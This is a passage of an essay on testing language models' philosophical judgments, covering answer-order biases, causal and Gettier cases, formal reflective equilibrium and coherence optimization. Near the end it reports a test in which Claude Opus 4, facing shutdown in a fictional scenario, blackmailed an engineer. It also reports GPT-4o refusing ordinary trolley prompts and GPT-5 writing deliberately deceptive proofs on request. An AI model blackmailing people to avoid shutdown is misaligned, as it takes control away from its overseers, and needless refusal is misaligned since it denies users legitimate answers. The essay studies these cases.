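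A balanced pair of questions can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias toward "yes" or "no", but when Huang replaced those words with the labels A and B, the model tended to pick the affirmative answer whatever the question was, with a bias of 0.42 out of 1. An aversion to the word "yes" may have hidden this before. More reasoning reduced the bias to 0.22 and weakened many of the others without removing them all. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases, but it favored one answer so strongly on nearly every dilemma that the test couldn't show how easily wording would sway it on a closer one. Biases were generally largest where a model was nearly undecided, and those are often the cases where philosophers would most like a second opinion.

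Huang's best remedy is to have the model state its decision in its own words and a second model classify the statement. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions correlated well (0.87) with numerical ratings of the same options. Many models therefore seem to have a fairly stable stance that a yes-or-no question distorts.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich 2026) shows how much can depend on a single prompt. An earlier paper, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that a reasoning model was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. That paper's prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich tried this prompt and three variants, 100 times each, on the lever case and on the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push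 a man in front of it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for some of the models.

| Model and case | Original | "No or Yes" order | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers to the original lever prompt. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training triggered by the request for advice ("Should I...?"). That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the full description also asked for advice and got "yes" 100% of the time. Mentioning the famous case by name must have contributed.

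"Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, although Himmelreich treats the variants as equivalent. A philosopher could consistently answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so GPT-4o-mini's jump to 92% isn't necessarily a contradiction. But the model probably wasn't drawing that distinction, since on the lever case it kept answering "Yes" after Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o's figure also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same model and prompt.

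### Causation cases with a disputed answer key

When the question is about causation, testers may have no reliable answer to compare with the model's. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) uses neuron diagrams, which the philosopher David Lewis made popular. Each circle stands for a neuron that fires or doesn't, and lines show which neurons stimulate or block others. In one much-discussed diagram, neuron C makes E fire and also blocks a back-up route by which A would have made E fire. Similarly, a poisoner might kill someone whom a second poisoner stood ready to kill if the first failed. C's firing seems to be a cause of E's, though E would have fired anyway. This counts against the simple theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

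Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 neuron diagrams in words and asked models whether the last neuron fires and what causes it to fire or not. GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one diagram and GPT-4 in 13. In a later round that asked for brief answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 14 fully right and 9 partly right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 fully right and 15 partly right, and o3-mini got only 2 fully right and 11 partly right.

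Whether a neuron fires follows from the rules of the diagram, so anyone can check that answer. To decide what causes what, Vervoort and Nikolaev accepted the verdicts that L. A. Paul and Ned Hall treat as intuitive in their book on causation, and used their own judgment for cases the book doesn't cover. They also developed a definition of "cause" that gives all these verdicts, but they did so by trying definitions on the same diagrams, so it can't independently confirm the verdicts. Paul and Hall had also concluded that nobody has a successful analysis of causation.

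One of the diagrams has the structure of this story. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her to survive, so if causes of causes are always causes, the boulder caused her survival. According to the answer key, it didn't. Gemini left out the neuron that corresponds to the boulder and matched the key. DeepSeek-R1 included it and so couldn't get full marks. Lewis, who held that causes of causes are causes, would have agreed with that answer, so the score on this diagram measures agreement with one side of a dispute.

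Vervoort and Nikolaev present nine diagrams in detail, nearly all from Paul and Hall's book, and GPT-4 was right about six of them. It was right about seven of the other 16, most of which were new. GPT-4 may have done better on the first nine because it had memorized published discussions, but difficulty could also explain the difference, since the new diagrams included the most complicated ones.

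Tests of models on Gettier cases are harder to find. The nearest work concerns whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true, which any sensible verdict on a Gettier case requires. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) expressed the belief with 18 different verbs and found that models' ability to make this distinction depended on the phrasing.

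### Contamination and how to build a new case

The trolley problem and Gettier's cases are widely available online, along with the usual verdicts and the reasons for them. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) holds that every current model encodes "a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature". If a case was in the training text, a good answer may show only that the model has retained it, a problem test designers call contamination. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* nevertheless kept the exact wording of earlier dilemmas so that the models' answers would be comparable with people's. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas are also word for word from earlier sources, and Huang accepts that the models may have seen them.

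Changing the surface details of a famous case makes it a little harder for a model to answer by pattern matching. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) turned the trolley problem into an airplane crash, and *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used 15 trolley cases that keep five lives against one and vary only the mechanism. A model might still recognize the plot. A stricter test keeps the surface details and changes a morally relevant fact. For example, if the five people on the track are already dead, nobody should divert the trolley toward a living person, and a model that still recommends pulling the lever has matched a pattern without judging the case.

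A tester can build a new Gettier case in the same spirit. The structure consists of good evidence, a false step and a conclusion that happens to be true, and it needs a setting that philosophers haven't used. Ines keeps bees. Her hives stand on scales that send their weights to her phone, and this evening the phone shows that hive 4 has gained two kilos. She concludes that at least one of her hives has gained weight today. But the supplier mixed up the transmitters, and the reading comes from a neighbour's hive. Hive 4 has gained nothing. Hive 6, whose scale is broken, has gained two kilos. The story then needs three companions:

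- an ordinary version, in which the reading really comes from hive 4 and Ines knows;
- a false version, in which none of her hives has gained weight;
- a look-alike, in which the transmitters are mixed up as before, but Ines also weighed hive 6 by hand this morning and this evening and found it heavier.

The look-alike is the most informative. It has everything that makes the original resemble a Gettier case, but Ines knows that one of her hives has gained weight, because she weighed it.

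*Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticizes most tests of moral competence for using prepackaged scenarios that highlight the relevant features. The tester should therefore mention the weighing in passing, among incidental details such as the weather and the price of jars. She should also keep the stories offline and try them on people first, in case readers fill in the details in ways she didn't intend.

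### Whether a verdict made from human text can add anything

One might argue that such tests are a waste of effort. A model's verdicts derive entirely from human writing and feedback, and whatever derives entirely from a body of evidence adds nothing to it. So philosophers, who already have the human judgments, learn nothing from the model's. Consulting a model about Smith may seem no better than buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true, as a man does in Wittgenstein's example.

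The argument proves too much. It would also imply that no one learns anything by working out that 17² is 289, and that models trained on human text can't prove theorems that no human has proved, which they have since done. The argument does show that a model's verdict isn't evidence independent of human judgments. But a model could still show what people's existing judgments imply for a new case, and no philosopher has read enough to do that alone.

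A more hopeful view is that a model compresses the judgments of millions of people, applies them more consistently than any one person would, and lacks some human biases. The compression would be valuable if people's errors were independent, because they would then tend to cancel out, but published texts can repeat one another's errors. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. A verdict that a thousand textbooks copied from one another may therefore influence a model far more than a careful objection that appeared once.

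Bentham's Bulldog notes that human intuitions often go wrong because people can't picture how large a problem is, and expects superintelligent systems to avoid standard mistakes of this kind. Humans don't set a high standard for avoiding bias, since the order and wording of cases sway even professional philosophers, but the models Cheung and colleagues tested fell below it.

Training on feedback makes the hopeful view harder to defend. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither the bias toward inaction nor the bias toward "no". The chatbot version showed both strongly. A third version, Centaur, whose developers had trained it further on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. So further training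 doesn't have to create these biases; it depends on what the training rewards. People who rate one answer at a time can't notice that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question. This is only one family of models, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces other biases to the training text and to the design of the models. But the comparison suggests that the hopeful view best fits the text-prediction version, which most people never use. A chatbot's answers mix the compressed judgments with its developers' and raters' ideas of how a chatbot should behave.

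### A protocol for testing a verdict

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) warn that models may imitate reasoning without understanding, and they call for tests to expose this. One could design such a test for verdicts about knowledge.

1. Write 20 stories like the one about Ines, some of them hard, each in its four versions. Decide in advance which results will count as a pass.
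2. Ask about each version in two ways, "Does Ines know that one of her hives has gained weight?" and "Does Ines fail to know it?", with "yes" printed first half the time. Also ask for a verdict in free text.
3. Repeat the questions with irrelevant details added. In one set the hives are blue, and in another Ines is a retired judge.
4. Put every question in a fresh conversation. Then ask some of them again directly after a clear case of knowledge, and directly after a clear case of ignorance.
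5. Repeat everything some weeks later. Where developers have released a model from both before and after feedback training, test both.

The yes-or-no questions in steps 2 and 3 come to 960 prompts, or 9,600 answers if the model answers each one ten times. The 3,000 answers from five leading models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) cost about $30, so this part might cost around $100. Adding stories is more useful than adding repetitions, because more answers about Ines would still concern only one case.

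Suppose that in the original version a model answers "yes" 10% of the time when asked whether Ines knows, and "no" 15% of the time when asked whether she fails to know. If we take "Ines knows" as the position, Huang's formulas give a stance of −0.75 and a pull of −0.05, so the model consistently denies that she knows. If it instead answered "no" to the second question 85% of the time, the stance would be −0.05 and the pull −0.75. The model would then tend to answer "no" to both questions without having a verdict about Ines, even though its answers to the first question would be the same.

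The verdict deserves some weight if the stance moves little, say by less than 0.2, when the wording, order, irrelevant details and date change, and if it reverses when Ines weighs the hive by hand. The free-text verdicts should also agree, and the pattern should hold in most of the 20 stories, at least as reliably as it does among people who read them. A philosopher could then treat the model's verdict on a new case roughly as she would a well-read colleague's, as a reason to re-examine her own if they differ, but she still couldn't treat it as a calibrated instrument. If the model's verdict is still that Ines doesn't know after she has weighed the hive, the model is probably repeating what philosophers wrote about similar stories. If that verdict appears in the original version only after feedback training, it is evidence about the training, and the philosopher should give it little weight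 when deciding whether Ines knows.

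## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure a machine could follow

Suppose a model passes all these tests and still disagrees with a philosopher about Ines. The philosopher can change her verdict, change the theory of knowledge behind it, or keep both and distrust the model. Many philosophers would describe this choice as part of the search for reflective equilibrium, a state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this search the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method is an obvious candidate for a machine because repeatedly comparing and revising sounds like something a program could do.

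### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman proposed the idea of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Someone who has seen one piece of copper conduct electricity can reasonably expect the next piece to do so, but someone who learns that one man in a room is a third son has no reason to expect the other men to be third sons. A rule to generalize from any observation would permit the second inference, which nobody accepts, so the rule needs amending. In other cases people keep the rule and give up the inference. For Goodman, rules and inferences need no justification beyond the agreement between them that these adjustments produce.

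John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. A person who is badly informed, frightened or likely to profit from the verdict doesn't meet these conditions. Considered judgments can be about single cases or general matters. A principle such as "whatever the majority wants is just" may seem plausible until someone thinks of a majority that bans a minority's religion. That person then has to give up either the principle or the judgment that the ban is unjust.

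Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, but some of these might have corrected the confident ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right convictions who also feels a weak, unclear attraction to equality and liberty. Counting only confident judgments would exclude that attraction from the start.

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and revises the few judgments that don't fit. In a wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and any of her judgments may change. Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979 as a fit between considered judgments, moral principles and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work.

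Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. She defends a principle to that effect by arguing that nobody deserves to suffer for things they aren't responsible for, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the claim about responsibility only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, her argument is circular and gives the principle no more support than it had in narrow equilibrium.

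### A version precise enough to run

For decades, few people tried to state the method exactly. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) turned it into a computer program. The program works with a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a fixed record of which sentences imply which. The agent's commitments are the sentences it currently accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles, and its content is the principles and everything that follows from them.

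Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. If N is the number of sentences, not counting negations, then

account = 1 − (a/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)²

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. To find *a*, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which the agent has no view. Systematicity rewards theories that get a lot of content from few principles. Faithfulness measures how far the agent has moved from where it began, and *f* is the number of initial commitments that it has dropped or now denies. The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

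score = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The program then does the following.

1. Start with the initial commitments and any theory.
2. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
3. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither of them changes anything.

If several options tie for best, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random.

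One of the examples that Beisbart and colleagues ran has seven sentences: two possible principles, P and Q, and five verdicts, *a* to *e*. P implies *a*, *b* and *c* and rules out *d*. Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *b*. The agent starts by accepting all five verdicts, which are consistent with each other but not with either principle. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. Working through the formulas gives these scores:

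| Revision | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Q, with *a* as a second principle | 0.970 |
| Commitments | the agent accepts Q and denies P and *b* | 0.987 |
| Theory | Q alone | 0.991 |
| Commitments | the agent stops accepting *a* | 0.992 |
| Theory, then commitments | no change, so the program stops | 0.992 |

The agent could have chosen Q alone at the start, but then account would have been 0.86 instead of 0.95. By the third revision everything else fits, and leaving *a* unexplained lowers account only from 1 to 0.98, because the formula squares the misfit and so penalizes small misfits lightly. The gain in simplicity now outweighs this loss. The agent has given up *b* because it conflicts with Q, and *a* only because nothing else supports it.

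At the first revision, P with *e* as a second principle scored the same as Q with *a*, and the program broke the tie at random. Had it chosen P with *e*, the agent would have ended up accepting P and *b* and denying *d*. So even a single agent can reach two opposed equilibria from the same judgments and weights.

This program always stops, unlike the machine in Wei Dai's comparison, which never signals that it has finished. It stops because no revision can lower the score and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations. It may stop at a combination that isn't the best overall, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points and found that the program reached a best combination 95% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the theory also implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing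 else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

A machine can therefore follow the procedure, but only after someone has written the list of sentences, worked out what implies what, and set the weights. In the Gettier case, someone must already have thought of the man with ten coins in his pocket. The search also takes a lot of computation. The agent can accept, deny or ignore each sentence, so seven sentences allow 2,187 positions and a hundred allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Beisbart and colleagues suggest letting the agent change one commitment at a time, which takes less computation and is closer to what people do.

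### Five judgments and two sets of weights

A smaller example shows how much depends on the weights. Someone makes five judgments about knowledge:

- A man looking at a red table in good light knows that it is red.
- A gambler with a lucky feeling doesn't know that the coin will land heads, even if it does.
- Smith doesn't know that Jones will get the job, since Jones won't.
- A mother who has seen proof of her son's guilt but can't believe it doesn't know that he is guilty.
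- Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The old rule that knowledge is justified true belief fits the first four judgments. A theory that adds a second rule, that a belief resting on a falsehood is never knowledge, fits all five. A theory's fit is the share of judgments it gets right, and its simplicity is 1 if it has one rule and 0.5 if it has two. Its score is the weighted sum of its fit and its simplicity.

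| Weights (fit, simplicity) | One rule | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 |

With equal weights the single rule wins, so the person is under pressure to revise her judgment about the ten coins. If she decides that Smith does know, the single rule's score rises to 1.00 and the pair's falls to 0.65. Her theory then scores higher because she has discarded the evidence against it. With a weight of 0.8 on fit and 0.2 on simplicity, the pair wins, and she doesn't have to revise any of her five judgments because the pair fits them all. The winner changes when the weight on fit is 5/7, or about 0.71. Two people could begin with the same judgments, make no mistakes, and disagree permanently about Gettier's case because one of them cares a little more about simplicity.

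Beisbart and colleagues consider choosing weights that give sensible results on familiar problems, letting the weights depend on the topic, or leaving them to whoever is doing the reflecting. Choosing weights for their sensible results is circular if those results are in dispute, and leaving the choice open means that the method gives little guidance. They also prove that if several sets of weights lead to the same best combinations, so does every mixture of those weights. A developer could therefore run the program with a few extreme settings and report which conclusions hold under all of them. In the example, the first four judgments do, but the fifth doesn't.

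The weight given to faithfulness also largely determines how conservative the method is, which answers a standing complaint that it is too conservative because it starts from what people already believe. Critics and defenders had rarely discussed this weight.

### Different starting points

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) simulates agents who meet cases one at a time, as epistemologists met the counterexamples that followed Gettier's. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as whether a thief took the diamond from Emma's pocket and whether someone else put another one there. An agent's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can suppress the intuition, change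 the typical case, change the limit, or postpone the decision.

The program guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium, so the only question is how many different equilibria they reach. Ten agents who began with different rules usually reached nearly ten. Ten agents who began with the same rule still diverged, and they diverged further when more of the cases came with intuitions, since each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They reliably came close to agreement only when they also met the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way and tended to resolve conflicts by the same means, which is true of no human community. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who do agree get there by talking to each other, which their agents can't do. Some choices in the design of their model also keep agents apart, such as never letting an agent reverse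 its verdict on a case.

Simulations with the program of Beisbart and colleagues, in which agents can reverse their earlier views, give a milder result. The simulations included 2,444 pairs of random starting points that each led to exactly one full equilibrium, and 648 of these pairs reached the same one. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. So reflection of this kind brings people somewhat closer together, but we shouldn't expect it to make them agree.

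Copies of a language model could easily start from the same point, consider cases in the same order and resolve conflicts in the same way. They would then agree far more than human philosophers do, but mostly because of what their developers had given them.

### Coherent mistakes and bad beginnings

Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that a person's rules and inferences can fit together perfectly and still be bad. Their example was the gambler's fallacy. Suppose a roulette player thinks that black is due after a long run of red. If he accepts this as a general principle and also accepts every bet that follows from it, he is in equilibrium even though his reasoning is bad.

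In the formal model he would even get a perfect score. He has one principle, he accepts everything that follows from it, and he has never had to change his mind, so all three measures equal 1 and the weights make no difference.

The usual reply is that the gambler has reached only a narrow equilibrium. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. The formal model can include this requirement by counting an inference as valid if it is valid given the background theories. If these include the claim that spins of the wheel are independent, then "black is due" contradicts them and is ruled out as a theory. The reply works for the gambler because probability theory has independent evidence, and anyone can record a few thousand spins. It works less well for ethics, because a slave-owner's background theories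 about human nature may have been as corrupt as his judgments, and he had no comparable way to test them.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium can also go wrong in its starting judgments. A person could be calm, well informed, disinterested and quite certain that people are occasionally obliged to kill a stranger at random. This counts as a considered judgment by Rawls's conditions, which don't restrict a judgment's content. If her other views fit it, or can be revised to fit it, she may reach an equilibrium that includes it, but most people would deny that she is justified in believing it. Kelly and McGrath concluded that the starting points should be exactly the judgments that a person is already justified in holding.

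Defenders of the method mostly reject this restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the process should settle what counts as justified, in light of every relevant theory, and that nobody is entitled to settle it beforehand. This is a fair answer for a person, who has to start somewhere and can revise her standards later. It is less reassuring for a machine's developer, who has to choose the initial judgments and for whom "start with what you have" means starting with whatever the training text and the raters supplied. Accepting the restriction doesn't help much either, because the developer would then need a test for justified judgments before running the procedure that was supposed to provide one. Yablo found the same circularity in Jackson's treatment of ethics.

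Another complaint is that the method excludes nothing. If every principle, argument and background theory may enter, and everything is open to revision, then opponents and supporters of thought experiments can both claim to follow it. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, lists disputes about method that do have "substantive bite", such as whether philosophers should trust verdicts about imaginary cases. We can't tell which side of these disputes a philosopher is on just from knowing that she seeks reflective equilibrium.

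The complaint is right about the informal method and partly wrong about the formal one. When the program ran from every possible set of starting commitments about seven sentences, typically about 870 of those sets led to a full equilibrium, and they led to only about 22 different equilibria. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views as unsystematic or inconsistent. Yet for every sentence, some equilibria included it and others included its negation. The method can show a person that her views don't fit together, but it can't settle whether Smith knows without relying on her starting commitments.

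### Coherence optimization in language models

Language models contain an enormous number of judgments, and a model can estimate how probable each one is given others. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use this to explain the surprising finding that models can sometimes become more accurate by working over their own answers, without new information about which are correct. They present their theory as a way of bringing reflective equilibrium to real language models.

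Take a list of questions and one answer to each. The coherence of the answers is

χ = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

where the probabilities come from a language model, called the prior. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, and without its minus sign it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down for someone who has the same model. Answers that make each other predictable are cheap to write down and therefore coherent.

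Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately doesn't always give the most coherent set. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations of other sauces, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

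Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling, because no computer can compare all possible sets of answers to a long list of questions. The program repeatedly picks a question at random, has the model answer it again after seeing the current answers to all the others, and replaces the old answer with the new one. In the long run, the more coherent a set of answers is, the more often the program arrives at it. A debate between two copies of a model is a special case with two questions, "Why is this claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?", in which each copy keeps revising its answer in response to the other's.

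The central theorem concerns a learner that is given correct answers to some of the questions. It looks for a full set of answers that matches the ones given, with a penalty for sets that are improbable under the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the result's worst-case accuracy, and show that this limit is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. They infer that a model trained on vast amounts of text is the best prior available. They acknowledge that the method with the highest guaranteed minimum is not necessarily the best method, and that they haven't compared theirs with its rivals.

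The proof assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference to the total, which is only roughly true of language models. A related result in the same paper shows how demanding the guarantee is. If χ* is the coherence of the true answers, N is the number of labels and δ is the chance of failure one accepts, then

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((−4χ* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 of them have labels, and δ is 0.01. If the prior assigns each true answer a probability of 93% given the earlier ones, encoding all the true answers takes about 1,050 bits. The formula then guarantees only that accuracy is at least −1.05, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be negative. To guarantee 76% accuracy, the prior would have to assign the true answers an average probability of about 99.93%. The method may work much better in practice than the theorem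 guarantees, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

Conceptual questions pose a more basic difficulty. Accuracy here means agreement with known correct answers, and N is the number of those answers. Nobody has such answers for questions about free will or Smith, and correct answers to arithmetic questions can't stand in for them, because the theorem requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of all the questions.

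In small experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave a model with one billion parameters 100 school mathematics problems at a time and ran 40 rounds of resampling. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 problems not used in the process, it rose from about 30% to about 40%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so the runs tended to get worse after their peak, and nobody could have known when to stop without an answer key. To keep the process stable, half of the new answers had to come from the model's original state, a requirement that serves roughly the same purpose as faithfulness in the formal model.

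In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to difficult mathematics problems. A very small model rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it read each solution alone. When it measured how much solutions to related problems supported each other, the honest ones scored higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false argument has to avoid truths that would expose it, and so fits poorly with related arguments. If that holds for philosophy, it would be valuable, because a bad argument often looks fine until someone asks what else it would prove. But GPT-5 was asked to write these deceptions, and mathematical truths are unusually closely connected.

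The results of a third experiment were less favorable to the theory. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as what to do after losing a job, and then resampled its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until the model was describing photosynthesis as "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike but no better justified. Qiu and colleagues chose this case because it showed the effect especially clearly, and two others showed it more weakly.

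They also discuss the gambler's problem under another name, asking whether the process might settle on something coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They answer that the prior contains so much knowledge that most falsehoods clash with it somewhere, and point out that defences of slavery eventually failed because they conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. That answer works well for conspiracy theories about the moon landing, but it is weaker for errors that most of the training text shares. For a model trained only on the books of a slave-owning society, universal rights might have been the incoherent idea. They concede that if true answers are less coherent under the prior than its average answer, the process may end in a coherent falsehood.

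Coherence optimization runs on real models, but its connection to reflective equilibrium is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. The formal model of reflective equilibrium separates principles from judgments and tracks which imply which, whereas coherence optimization treats them all as answers and measures how well they predict one another. One answer can predict another without supporting it. In many countries, for example, a person's view on income tax helps to predict her view on abortion, although neither view is a reason for the other. Rewarding predictability would push a model toward the usual combination of opinions, but a philosopher would want it to examine why people tend to hold those opinions together. Adding principles to the list of questions and requiring the model to derive its verdicts from them could bring the two procedures closer, with a proof checker for the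 strictly deductive steps.

### Alignment training and principles that can't move

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares the method with the training that makes models safe and useful. Developers begin with a mass of human text full of conflicting moral opinions, much as a person begins with unsorted intuitions. They filter it, collect judgments about good and bad answers, state general principles, test the result and repeat the process. Brophy thinks developers may have arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium unintentionally, and that pursuing it deliberately would give their systems a better ethical justification than a record of acceptable outputs can.

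His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. This resembles the half of reflective equilibrium in which principles correct judgments, but it lacks the half in which judgments correct principles. As Brophy notes, the constitution stays fixed during training, so a bad result can change the model's answers but never the principle that produced them. In the terms of the formal model, the program repeatedly performs step 3 and skips step 2. Developers can bring the process closer to an equilibrium by rewriting the constitution before training the next model, but then people are doing the reflecting.

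Other parts of the comparison are analogies. Rawls counts a judgment as considered only if the person was calm and had nothing to gain. A language model has no obvious counterpart to being calm, though a developer could keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the wording and order of a question change. Brophy accepts that models may lack consciousness, emotion and genuine understanding, and offers the method as a guide for developers, not a description of what happens inside a model. As a guide, the comparison is useful mainly because it identifies the missing step.

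Whether to supply that step is a hard question. Brophy recommends principles that carry a lot of weight but remain open to revision, since fixed rules cope badly with cases that nobody foresaw. He also mentions a test from May 2025 in which Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown in a fictional scenario, blackmailed an engineer. He takes this as evidence that training on surface behaviour isn't enough. The model's conduct also conflicted with its principles, and it could remove that conflict either by no longer blackmailing people or by adopting a principle that permits blackmail in self-defence. Under a score like the one in the formal model, the choice between them would depend on the weights. A machine that does philosophy needs to be able to propose changes to its principles, but a developer who wants it to be safe may reasonably insist that a person approve them first.

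## Recognizing questions that have no answer as posed

In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, an agent has no way to record that a sentence answers a confused question and so doesn't belong on the list. Philosophers often want to call one another's questions confused, and for a century they have disagreed about when they are justified in doing so.

### Five defects

The simplest defect is an undefined term. Carnap imagined someone who says that some things are "teavy" and others aren't, but who can't say even roughly what makes a thing teavy. "Is this table teavy?" then has no answer, however carefully anyone examines the table. A question with a false presupposition, such as the question about when Smith learned that Jones would get the job, uses words that everybody understands but assumes something untrue.

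In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle illustrated the category mistake with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. The visitor takes the University for one more building, when it is the way everything he has seen is organized. Ryle thought that philosophers make the same mistake when they look for a mind behind people's intelligent behaviour. Nobody disputes his diagnosis of the visitor, but his diagnosis of the philosophers depends on a theory of mind that most of them reject.

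Some questions lack a parameter. Suppose one light flashes on Earth and another on the Moon, and an observer on Earth, after allowing for the time the light took to arrive, calculates that they flashed together. A traveller passing Earth toward the Moon at half the speed of light, making the same allowance, will calculate that they flashed about 0.74 seconds apart. According to relativity neither is wrong, so "Did the lights flash at the same time?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference. Other questions have an answer but leave out a fact needed to work it out. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog, when the vet prescribed five milligrams per kilogram. The owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight, but the dog has one, so there is a correct dose, whereas no frame of reference is the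 correct one.

Finally, a concept may be indeterminate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined that surgeons replace some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. He survives if they replace 1% of his cells, but not if they replace nearly all of them. Parfit argued that in the middle of the range "Will I survive?" is an empty question, because someone who knows how many cells were replaced knows everything there is to know. Many people find this unbelievable and feel that the person who wakes up must either be Parfit or not. Whether the question is ill-posed is therefore itself a philosophical question, which is never the case with "teavy".

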